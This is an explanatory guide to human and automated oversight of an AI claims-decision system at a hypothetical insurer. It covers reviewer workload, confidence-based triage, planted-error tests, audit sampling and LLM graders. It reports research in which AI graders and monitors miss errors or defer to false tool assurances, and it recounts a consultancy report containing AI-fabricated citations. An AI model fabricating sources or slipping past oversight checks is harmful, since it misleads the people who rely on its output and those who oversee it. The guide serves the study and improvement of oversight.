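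*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit of being right. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when participants could earn a bonus for doing the task properly.

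A paragraph arguing that "the damage appears to result from a long-standing leak" is little help to an insurer's claims handler, because she would have to read the file to check it. If she were given a link to the line in the plumber's report that dates the leak, next to the policy clause on gradual damage, she might be able to check the claim in half a minute.

An explanation of a wrong answer tends to present the evidence for it, so the reviewer's screen should also show the evidence against it. Such evidence often exists. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A reviewer who saw only the final output would not have seen that evidence, though the study didn't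 test human reviewers and the annotating model could have made mistakes.

### A second reader

Having two people check each case only helps if they miss different errors. Two handlers who each independently catch half of the errors will together catch 75%, but if they miss the same ones, they will together catch only half. In Skitka and colleagues' study, two-person flight crews did no better than individuals, which suggests that people working side by side don't check independently. The second handler should therefore decide without seeing the first one's decision.

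Even then, the rule for combining their decisions matters. Suppose the system is wrong on 4% of 10,000 claims, each handler wrongly overrules 1% of correct recommendations, and either can overrule the system alone. The pair would miss 100 errors and wrongly overrule about 191 correct recommendations, making 291 wrong decisions in total. One handler alone would make 296, so the insurer would pay for twice the hours to avoid about five wrong decisions. It would do better to send the pair's disagreements, about 390 a month, to a senior handler.

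The second reader could also be another AI system, which is much cheaper. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, and together they caught 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also add up when several systems' results are pooled. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where he had deleted information from a paper. This is a good reason for the insurer to check for missing documents with a fixed list and ordinary software.

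An AI reader can also defer to another tool, much as people do. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis program, some of which were false. False assurances that a safety check existed lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, whereas false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but the gain for another model was smaller and not statistically significant. If the insurer adds an AI reader, it should give that reader the claim file without the first system's statement that everything is in order.

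### How many cases one person can check

*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the European Union allows airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes without a break, though little is known about how their performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), an aviation security research centre, describes one study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. These figures don't carry over to claims handling, which is slower and more varied, but few other occupations have set any limit.

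Without a limit, review can become less thorough as output grows. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review). Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

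The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

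The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which He and colleagues see as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals are a crude measure because a faulty change can stay in place unnoticed. Reviewers can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment. The study therefore shows fairly clearly that human review declined, but it is much less clear how this affected quality.

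In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 41% of surveyed developers felt pressure to review faster than before, and some linked the volume of AI-assisted work to shallow or missed reviews. Most respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more pull requests to review, along with low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers.

Reading outputs is only part of the work of oversight. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. These developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dissanayake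 and colleagues' experiment with hidden faults shows the danger of relying on tests in this way.

The insurer can base its limit on how long a careful check took in its pre-launch trial. If a full check takes 13 minutes, a handler can do four or five an hour. When too many claims arrive, a limit makes the queue grow, and the head of claims can see that she needs more staff. Without a limit, handlers spend less time on each check, which she may not notice.

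### Stated confidence

If people can't check everything carefully, it helps to know where errors are likely. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial in which 72 physicians assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers put serious errors into three of ChatGPT's recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light, based on the average rating from three other kinds of language model.

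The group with ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, and the ratings required little beyond extra model runs. However, the trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which of them helped. A green light on a wrong recommendation could also make people check it less, and the overall score doesn't measure how often that happened.

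### Sending only some cases to people

The insurer could go further and let confident recommendations take effect without review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined this approach for Scale AI, a company that works on AI evaluation, in *READY or Not*. They asked 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and had each system state its confidence in each answer. They used half of the cases to choose a confidence cut-off below which a person would review the answer, then tested that cut-off on the other half. A system qualified if the confidence interval for its combined accuracy with its reviewers was entirely above 76%.

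| System | Right without review | Cases sent to people | Estimated right after review | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | No |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.68, compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4). GLM-5.2's estimate was just over the target, but the lower end of its range was not. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, too few to set a workable cut-off. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence identified errors, so a deployer has to test the two separately.

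The exact percentages deserve some caution. Each system has only certain cut-offs available, so some send more cases to people than the target requires. More importantly, Chatrath and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that reviewers would be right on 90% of the cases they received. GPT-5.4 would not qualify if reviewers' accuracy were below about 81%, and Sonnet 5 would not qualify if it were below about 68%. Their accuracy may be lower than assumed because they get the cases on which the system is least confident, which are probably harder than average, and because the system's answer may influence them.

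Selecting answers for review also lets through confident errors. Going by the figures, about 16% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers and 22% of GPT-5.4's were wrong. Some Gemini models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, although none of those tested reached 72% accuracy overall.

### Reviewing 10,000 claims or 2,000

Suppose a full review takes the insurer's handlers 13 minutes per claim, with ten spent reading the file and three spent reading the summary and deciding. If each handler has 120 hours a month for review, fully reviewing all 10,000 claims takes about 2,170 hours, or 18 handlers. Fully reviewing a fifth of them takes about 430 hours, or four handlers, which is slightly less time than the 500 hours needed to check all 10,000 by reading only the summaries.

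As before, the table assumes that the system is wrong on 4% of claims and that handlers catch half of the errors they see and overrule 1% of correct recommendations. It also assumes that a good selection rule would put 240 of the 400 errors among the 2,000 chosen claims.

| Claims reviewed | Hours a month | Errors caught | Right recommendations overruled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
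| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| All 10,000 | 2,170 | 200 | 96 | 296 |
| 2,000 well selected | 430 | 120 | 18 | 298 |
| 2,000 at random | 430 | 40 | 19 | 379 |

Reviewing just the selected claims does almost as much good as reviewing everything, in a fifth of the time. The other 8,000 claims have an error rate of 2%, and at that rate these handlers introduce about as many errors as they catch. If they reviewed those claims too, they would catch 80 errors and spoil 78 correct recommendations. Selection may also keep them more alert, since one in eight of the recommendations they review would be wrong, instead of one in 25.

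The result would change if handlers caught 75% of the errors they saw. Full review would then leave 196 wrong decisions and selective review 238, and full review would take about 40 extra hours of work for each additional wrong decision it prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the claims, but the case for reviewing more of them gets stronger as handlers catch more errors.

No handler sees the 160 errors outside the selection, and if the selection is based only on confidence, some of them could be wrong refusals. If 60 were wrong refusals, each five times as bad as a wrong payment, the total harm would be 60 × 5 + 100 = 400, compared with 160 if all were wrong payments. The insurer could avoid this by sending every recommended refusal to a handler. If there are 1,200 of these, it could add 600 payments where the system is unsure or known to be weak, such as those for water damage,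 and 200 payments chosen at random. The random payments could reveal problems that the selection rule doesn't anticipate, such as a new kind of flood claim on which the system is confidently wrong.

### Conditions for effective review

None of these designs will work if the handler can't act on what she finds. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewers need enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do it. They add that organisations must assign the role explicitly, train people for it and give them time and resources. The framework draws together research from several fields and its authors haven't tested it as a whole, but the insurer can check the main conditions one by one.

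| Condition | What it means for the insurer | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Handlers can decide claims correctly by themselves | Give them claims with known answers and no recommendation |
| Time | They have about 13 minutes for each full review | Compare the time they spend with the time careful checks took in the trial |
| Information | They see the whole file and know where the system is weak | Test whether someone could find known errors using only the normal screen |
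| Authority | Their decision takes effect without a manager's approval | Count how many overrules managers reverse, and check whether the reversals were right |
| No penalty | Overruling doesn't harm their pay, targets or appraisal | Compare the targets and appraisals of handlers who overrule often with those of equally accurate colleagues |

Penalties for disagreeing can be small and unintended. If confirming a recommendation takes one click and overruling it takes a written justification, a handler with a daily quota loses time whenever she disagrees. The insurer could count an overruled recommendation as more work towards the quota, or ask for a short reason whether the handler confirms or overrules. It should also survey handlers anonymously about whether they feel free to disagree, because records don't include the times a handler disagreed but confirmed anyway.

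### Planted errors and the override rate

The insurer can measure how many errors handlers catch by placing known errors in their normal queue. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds images of weapons and other prohibited items to X-rays of real bags and records whether screeners notice. The insurer could take errors the system has made, change the names and dates, and tell handlers in advance that such cases will appear. The software must recognise the planted cases so that decisions on them don't lead to real letters or payments.

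If 20 handlers each get four planted errors a month, the extra work is about 17 hours, plus the senior handlers' time to prepare the cases. If they catch 48 of the 80, the detection rate is 60%, with an interval of about 49% to 70%. That is precise enough to judge the review process, but each handler's own results are too imprecise to judge them individually. After five months, a handler who had caught 12 of 20 could have a true rate from 39% to 78%. Showing handlers what they missed may also help them improve, as it seemed to for the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied.

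When people review only selected outputs, some of the planted errors have to be added before the selection step. Handlers at the insurer might catch half of the errors they see, but if the selection rule sends them only 60% of all errors, the whole process catches 30%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI companies, counting the planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers.

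Managers often watch the override rate instead, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, because the software records it automatically. This rate equals ec + (1 − e)f, so it counts both the errors a handler caught and the correct recommendations she wrongly rejected. Two handlers with the same rate can therefore have very different results. Suppose each gets 500 claims, 20 of which the system got wrong.

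| | Handler A | Handler B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 10 | 5 |
| Right recommendations overruled | 5 | 10 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong decisions left | 15 | 25 |

Handler A reduces the number of errors below the system's 20, while handler B increases it. A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous, since a fall could mean that the system has improved or that handlers have stopped checking. Setting a minimum rate would be worse still, because a handler could meet it by overruling correct recommendations. Senior handlers can tell A from B only by re-examining samples of the claims each handler overruled and confirmed, without knowing which are which.

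## Auditing outputs after launch

Planted errors measure how often the insurer's handlers catch mistakes, but not how many wrong decisions reach claimants. To estimate that, an auditor draws a random sample of final decisions, has experienced people work out what each one should have been, and counts the mismatches. The method is old and fairly simple, but it is hard to keep good enough records and to stop the decisions on file from influencing the people who grade the claims.

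### What to record

An auditor has to reconstruct what the system and the handler had in front of them on the day. For each claim, the insurer should keep:

- the documents and data that the system received, as they stood then
- the versions of the model, the instructions and the cut-offs
- the full output, with any confidence score and any error messages from the surrounding software
- what the handler's screen showed, how long she spent and what she decided
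- anything that happened later, such as a complaint or an appeal

Error messages are easy to leave out of an audit. Wang and colleagues annotated 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and also searched a larger set of raw records by keyword. They found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent wrote. Most of the labels published with those runs attributed the failure to a different agent.

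For agents, the log also needs to include the intermediate steps. In the annotated runs, the original fault typically occurred about a fifth of the way through, long before the visible failure, so a log of only the final output would not have included it.

### Drawing the sample

A computer should pick the claims at random from all of the month's final decisions, including refusals that nobody appealed. If a manager picks them, or the auditor takes the first 400 of the month, those claims may differ from the rest in ways nobody notices.

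Suppose the auditor samples 400 of the 10,000 decisions and finds 12 wrong. That is an error rate of 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 5.2% (by the Wilson formula used before launch), or 170 to 520 wrong decisions a month. The handlers' error rate before the insurer had the system was 5%, just inside that interval, so this audit alone doesn't quite prove that decisions have improved.

It takes more claims to notice a change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one error rate, p₁, to another, p₂, each of the two audits needs about

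7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

claims. For a doubling from 3% to 6%, that is about 750 claims in each audit. Two audits of 400 would detect the doubling only about half the time. A cheaper option is to pool earlier audits. If the rate held steady for six months, comparing this month's 400 claims with the previous 2,400 also gives a chance of about 80%.

A simple random sample contains few of the cases that matter most. If 1,200 of the month's 10,000 decisions are refusals, a sample of 400 will include only about 48 of them. The auditor can instead draw 200 refusals and 200 payments, then weight the results by each group's share of the month's decisions.

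| | Refusals | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the month | 1,200 | 8,800 |
| Decisions audited | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions found | 12 | 5 |
| Error rate | 6% | 2.5% |
| Estimated wrong decisions in the month | 72 | 220 |

Dividing the 17 errors by 400 would give 4.25%, which is too high because refusals make up a much larger share of the sample than of the month's decisions. Weighting each rate by its share of the month's decisions gives 0.12 × 6% + 0.88 × 2.5%, or about 2.9%. The separate rates are more useful than the total. If a wrong refusal is five times as bad as a wrong payment, wrong refusals account for about a quarter of the month's errors but 62% of the harm.

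With 200 refusals, the interval around 6% runs from about 3.5% to 10%, compared with about 2% to 17% with 48. However, the estimate of the total becomes slightly less precise, with a margin of about 1.9 percentage points instead of 1.7. The weighting works for any group the auditor wants to examine closely, such as water damage claims, as long as every claim has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

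### Grading without seeing the decision

Two senior handlers grade each claim separately, as they did before launch, without seeing the system's recommendation or the final decision. Each writes down whether the insurer should have paid, and the auditor compares their answers with what the insurer did.

Suppose the first grader's answer contradicts the final decision on 10 of the 400 claims in the simple random sample, and the second grader's on 9, with 7 claims in common. A third senior handler settles the five claims on which the graders differ and finds that the insurer was wrong on all five. Added to the 7 that both graders contradicted, this makes 12 errors.

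The graders agree on 395 of 400 claims, or almost 99%. Their kappa (agreement beyond chance) is about 0.94 on whether to pay or refuse a claim, but only about 0.73 on whether the insurer's decision was wrong, because errors are much rarer than refusals. The audit counts errors, so 0.73 is the figure to report.

These numbers also allow a rough estimate of how many errors both graders missed. The second grader found 7 of the first grader's 10, so she may find about 70% of all errors. If so, her 9 errors are 70% of about 13. The graders found 12 between them, so they probably both missed one. This assumes that they miss errors independently. Both will tend to miss errors in difficult claims, so the number they both missed is probably higher.

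Even careful reviewers miss defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people label 80 conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, without seeing any automated scores. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but kappa was only 0.61. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common, and seven of the eight disagreements were over real defects that one person had overlooked. An audit that relied on the second person alone would have missed at least six real defects.

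### Tracing each error

Next, the auditor works out where each of the 12 errors began. In this example, the handler overruled a correct recommendation in four of them and confirmed a wrong one in the other eight. For those eight, the auditor reruns the logged version of the system and changes one thing at a time.

| Where it began | What the auditor finds | How to confirm it | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
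| Data | The plumber's report reached the insurer but not the system | Add the report and rerun | 3 |
| Instructions | No rule covered losses that began before a policy was renewed | Add a rule and rerun | 2 |
| Model | The file was complete and the rule clear, but the model misread an exclusion | Rerun several times without changes | 3 |
| Reviewer | The recommendation was right and the handler overruled it | Ask her why, and check what her screen showed | 4 |

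A handler also missed each of the eight confirmed errors, so each has a second cause. If the plumber's report was missing from her screen too, the fault lies with whoever designed the screen. Twelve errors are too few to show which cause is most common (3 out of 12 is compatible with a true share of anything from 9% to 53%), but the table shows what the insurer could fix.

A correction that works on the claims the system got wrong may not work on others. Liu and Gao found this when trying to make language models more sceptical of false notes about computer code. Rewording the notes as statements to verify raised one model's accuracy from 64% to 82% on the cases they used to choose the wording. On new cases, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. As before launch, the insurer should test any new rule on fresh claims, including ones the system already gets right.

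Tracing also lets staff help people outside the sample. The audit finds 12 wrong decisions out of perhaps 300 that month. Once the auditor knows that plumbers' reports went missing when they arrived in a separate email, staff can search the log for all such claims and reopen them.

### Language models as graders

Grading 400 claims twice, at 13 minutes each, takes about 175 hours of senior handlers' time. A language model could grade all 10,000 for much less money, a method researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". The insurer would give the model the claim file, the final decision and the acceptance criteria, and ask it to flag decisions that look wrong.

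To test such a grader, people grade some of the same claims without seeing its verdicts. They then measure its sensitivity, which is the share of wrong decisions that it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of right decisions that it does not flag.

A model that checks AI outputs can agree with human experts most of the time and still miss most of the errors. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a grader that approved everything would have agreed with the experts more than 92% of the time. A majority vote of the 14 models rejected only 19% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever at least four models rejected it raised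 this to 31%.

Newer models can do much better on at least some tasks. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow the norms of research integrity, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each agreed with the majority of three human graders on about 91% of cases, with a kappa of about 0.86. Across a larger set of responses, the two models agreed with each other 96% of the time, so they probably share some mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A second model is therefore a much less informative check than a person.

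Graders also err in different directions. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) describes an overly strict grader of legal answers, which wrongly failed 10.8% of the answers and wrongly passed 0.9%. *UDHRBench* (2026) found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed human rights violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar also refused to judge many of the bad responses, so excluding its refusals would have made bad responses look rarer than they were.

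A grader's accuracy can also vary between criteria. For *ATOD* (2026), a test of dialogue systems, a person checked 2,880 automated verdicts and agreed with 94% of them overall, but with only 82% of those about whether an unprompted suggestion was useful. For the insurer, a grader that reliably spots a quotation from the wrong policy might be poor at judging whether a quoted clause applies.

A consistent grader can still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as graders in about 541,000 judgments. They showed pairs of answers in both orders, so an unbiased grader should have preferred the answer shown first half the time. Two models differed from that rate by more than 12 percentage points, although they were almost perfectly consistent when asked again. If the insurer uses a grader to compare two versions of its system, it should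 show the grader each pair of answers in both orders.

Norman and colleagues warn that 85% agreement on one popular benchmark corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. This contrast probably overstates the role of chance, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if the two answers were equally common. The 85% figure excludes comparisons that people scored as ties, which may account for much of the gap between 0.70 and 0.48.

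An automated grader can record a problem without anyone finding out. Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering agent with a built-in language model that graded its conversations and an automated gate that was supposed to stop faulty versions. In one batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the gate reported none. But the researchers found suspected faults described in the grader's notes on 125 of 220 conversations. The grader could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". The gate didn't use those scores anyway; it reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks. The study covered one product with simulated customers, but it is a good reason to trace a few known errors from the grader to the person who should hear about them.

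Graders can defer to other tools too. In Liu and Gao's experiments, false assurances lowered the detection of security flaws. One model disputed 80% of false alarms in its ordinary audits but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers asked it directly to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the claims in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false assurances. So it could usually identify a false assurance when told to check, but it seldom checked in ordinary audits. The insurer's grader should therefore check each factual statement in a separate step.

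### Correcting a grader's count

If the insurer knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the share of decisions that the grader flags. Let θ be the true share of wrong decisions. The grader correctly flags a share sensitivity × θ, and wrongly flags a share (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ). The observed share is the sum of the two, and solving for θ gives

θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

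Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models.

Suppose the grader flags 6% of the insurer's decisions as wrong, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.96. The true error rate is then (0.06 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.76, or about 2.6%. Of 10,000 decisions, about 263 are wrong, and the grader flags about 210 of those. It also flags about 390 of the 9,737 correct decisions, so nearly two-thirds of its flags are false.

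The corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. At a specificity of 0.95 instead of 0.96, it would be 1.3%, and at 0.97 it would be 3.9%. The insurer has to estimate specificity from claims that people have graded. With 300 claims known to be right and 100 known to be wrong, the interval around 2.6% runs from zero to a little over 5%, which is wider than the interval from having people grade 400 random claims.

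Lee and colleagues find that, for a given number of human grades, the correction is most useful when about half of the outputs are wrong and the grader is very accurate. They tested seven models on Chatbot Arena, a large set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human grading alone. A cheaper model was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The insurer's errors are rare, so it would get a better estimate by having people grade a random sample.

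If staff check the grader on equal numbers of passed and failed claims, the auditor has to weight the two groups by their real sizes, just as with refusals and payments. Otherwise the grader can appear to catch a larger share of errors than it does. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), people checked 225 answers that the grader had passed and 225 that it had failed. They found 22 wrong answers in the first group and 216 in the second, so the grader seems to have caught 216 of 238 wrong answers, or 91%. But if a grader with the same share of wrong answers in each group passed 94% of 10,000 outputs, about 920 of the 9,400 it passed and 576 of the 600 it failed would be wrong. It would have caught only 39% of the errors.

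Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the true error rate changes, provided the grader remains as accurate on right outputs and on wrong ones as it was before. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this accuracy can vary with the model being graded. He measured graders by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect grader. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. Using the same correction for both models in such a case can make the worse one look better, with apparent confidence. The insurer should therefore measure the grader again after any major change to the system it grades.

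If the grader flags nothing, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true defect rate. Zhang and colleagues' gate flagged nothing, and they point out that this result therefore gave no indication of how many defects there were.

The insurer would do better to use its grader to choose which claims people examine. Suppose the senior handlers grade a random 100 of the 600 flagged decisions and a random 300 of the 9,400 unflagged ones. If 35 of the first group and 2 of the second are wrong, the estimate is 35% × 600 + 0.67% × 9,400, or about 270 wrong decisions (2.7% of the total). The margin of error is roughly 1 percentage point, compared with 1.6 for a simple random sample of 400, and the auditor gets 37 errors to trace instead of about 11.

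This estimate doesn't depend on the grader's sensitivity or specificity. A poor grader makes it less precise but doesn't bias it. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a more elaborate version in simulations, with people checking 5% to 15% of cases. Its estimates remained valid when the graders were biased, when they made the same mistakes as each other, and when they all failed on the same 8% of cases.

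### Watching for change between audits

An audit describes last month's claims, but the cases can change at any time, which researchers call drift. At the insurer, the error rate after review is 10.8% for water damage claims and 2.1% for the rest. Water damage is normally a tenth of all claims, so the overall rate is about 3%. If a storm raises water damage to 30% of claims, the overall rate rises to 0.3 × 10.8% + 0.7 × 2.1%, or 4.7%, even though neither the system nor the handlers have changed.

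The insurer can see this coming without an audit by counting water-damage claims every day. It can also track the share of recommended refusals, the share of files with missing documents, and the time handlers spend on each claim. These measures can show a change much faster than an audit. If the system normally recommends refusing 12% of about 2,500 claims a week, chance alone will usually keep the weekly number of recommended refusals between 268 and 332. A week with 350 deserves an explanation, which might be a supplier's update, a rise in fraud or a new type of claim. A high count is therefore a reason to sample extra claims for grading, but it isn't evidence of error by itself.

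Some changes don't appear in any of these counts. If a court rules that a common exclusion is invalid, the claims will look the same as before and the system will keep refusing them. The legal department has to tell the team that runs the system, and the senior handlers have to update the settled answers used for testing.

### What appeals reveal

Many claimants who are wrongly refused never appeal, so an insurer can receive few appeals and still make many wrong refusals. The number of appeals can also fall because the insurer has made its refusal letters harder to understand.

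The audit can estimate how many errors the appeals miss. If 4 of the 12 wrongly refused claimants in the sample of refusals had appealed, there are about three wrong refusals for each successful appeal. This ratio is rough and will differ between groups of claimants, so the insurer shouldn't use it to compare them. The share of appeals that succeed is no better a measure, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

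Appeals and complaints are much better than an audit sample of 400 at catching very rare errors, because the person affected may well notice them. Organisations should therefore trace the error behind each successful appeal as they would one found in the audit, and check whether several appeals have the same cause.

Outsiders can find errors that everyone involved has missed. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The department published the report on 4 July 2025, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI 'made up citations' in report*. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Fortune, 2025).

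Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, discovered the problem when he found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues, according to Cyber Daily. A corrected version of the report appeared in early October, three months after the original. Deloitte admitted it had used AI. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) counted more than a dozen deleted references and footnotes. The department later said Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

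Rudge knew the field well enough to recognise that his colleagues hadn't written some of the work attributed to them. Either organisation could have found the problem before publication with a simpler check. If one in ten of a report's references is invented, looking up 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one, and software could look up all of them. Neither check would show whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it. To check the court quotation, someone would have had to read the judgment.

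### When to pause or withdraw the system

Before it sees any audit results, the insurer should decide what would make it pause the system, for the same reason that it fixed its launch criteria in advance. Suppose it accepts an error rate of 3% and wants to know if the rate doubles. It could pause the system if an audit finds 19 or more wrong decisions in a simple random sample of 400 claims. An audit will reach that limit about 3.5% of the time if the true rate is 3%, and about 88% of the time if it is 6%. Comparing an audit with a fixed limit takes fewer claims than comparing two audits, because only one of the two numbers is subject to sampling error.

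But the insurer audits every month, so even if nothing has changed, it has about a one in three chance of reaching the limit at least once in a year. Its first response should therefore be one that does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A weekly count is outside its normal range | Grade 100 extra claims of the affected type |
| Three successful appeals in a month have the same cause | Search the log for other claims with that cause and reopen them |
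| An audit finds 19 or more wrong decisions in 400 | Trace the errors and grade another 400 claims at once |
| The second sample also reaches 19 | Pause the system for the claim types responsible |
| Staff confirm a privacy breach | Pause the system the same day |
| The same fault returns after two attempts to fix it, or the insurer can't show that decisions are better than without the system | Withdraw the system |

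The right limit also depends on what happens during a pause. Before launch, handlers working alone got 5% of claims wrong. After the storm, the error rate with the system is 4.7%, so pausing it for all claims could make decisions slightly worse, as well as slower. For water damage the rate is 10.8%, so handlers might well do better alone. The insurer needs to know the handlers' unaided error rate for each type of claim, and it needs enough handlers for the extra work.

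Someone outside the claims department should have the authority to order a pause, since the head of claims has to deal with the backlog a pause causes. Before restarting, the insurer should rerun its settled claims and then repeat the staged launch for the claim types it paused. It should also write to the people whose claims it wrongly refused in the meantime, because most won't know their claims were valid.

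## Who audits, and what the law requires

In the audits described above, the insurer examines itself. It draws the sample, chooses the graders and decides who reads the results. Other people could examine the same system, but they would have different access to it and different reasons to find or overlook a fault.

| Who examines the system | Access | Expertise | Incentives | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
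| The team that runs it | Every record, every day | Knows the system and the cases | Any fault it finds is probably its own | Mistakes in its own assumptions, such as a badly chosen target |
| Internal audit | Any record or member of staff, on request | Knows the organisation, but perhaps not statistics or AI | Independent of the claims department, but has the same employer | Faults inside the supplier's model |
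| Paid outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Has seen many systems, but few of this organisation's cases | Wants the client to hire it again | Questions the client didn't ask |
| Regulator | Can often compel answers | Varies, and specialists are scarce | Answers to the public, with limited staff | Organisations that nobody complains about |
| Researchers and journalists, without the deployer's consent | Published documents, their own tests and people willing to talk | Sometimes deeper than anyone else's | Gain from finding faults and owe the deployer nothing | Anything that leaves no public trace |

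Chris Rudge could spot Deloitte's invented references only because the Australian government had published the report. Outsiders can check an insurer's refusal letter only if the claimant shows it to them.

A paid auditor can see the insurer's records but often not the supplier's system. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, notes that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the supplier's software and training data. An auditor without that access can still count errors by grading a sample of decisions from the insurer's records, but will find it harder to learn why the model made those errors.

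### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An organisation usually chooses and pays its own outside auditor. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo and colleagues tested how this affects pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal arrangement, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and re-measured some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

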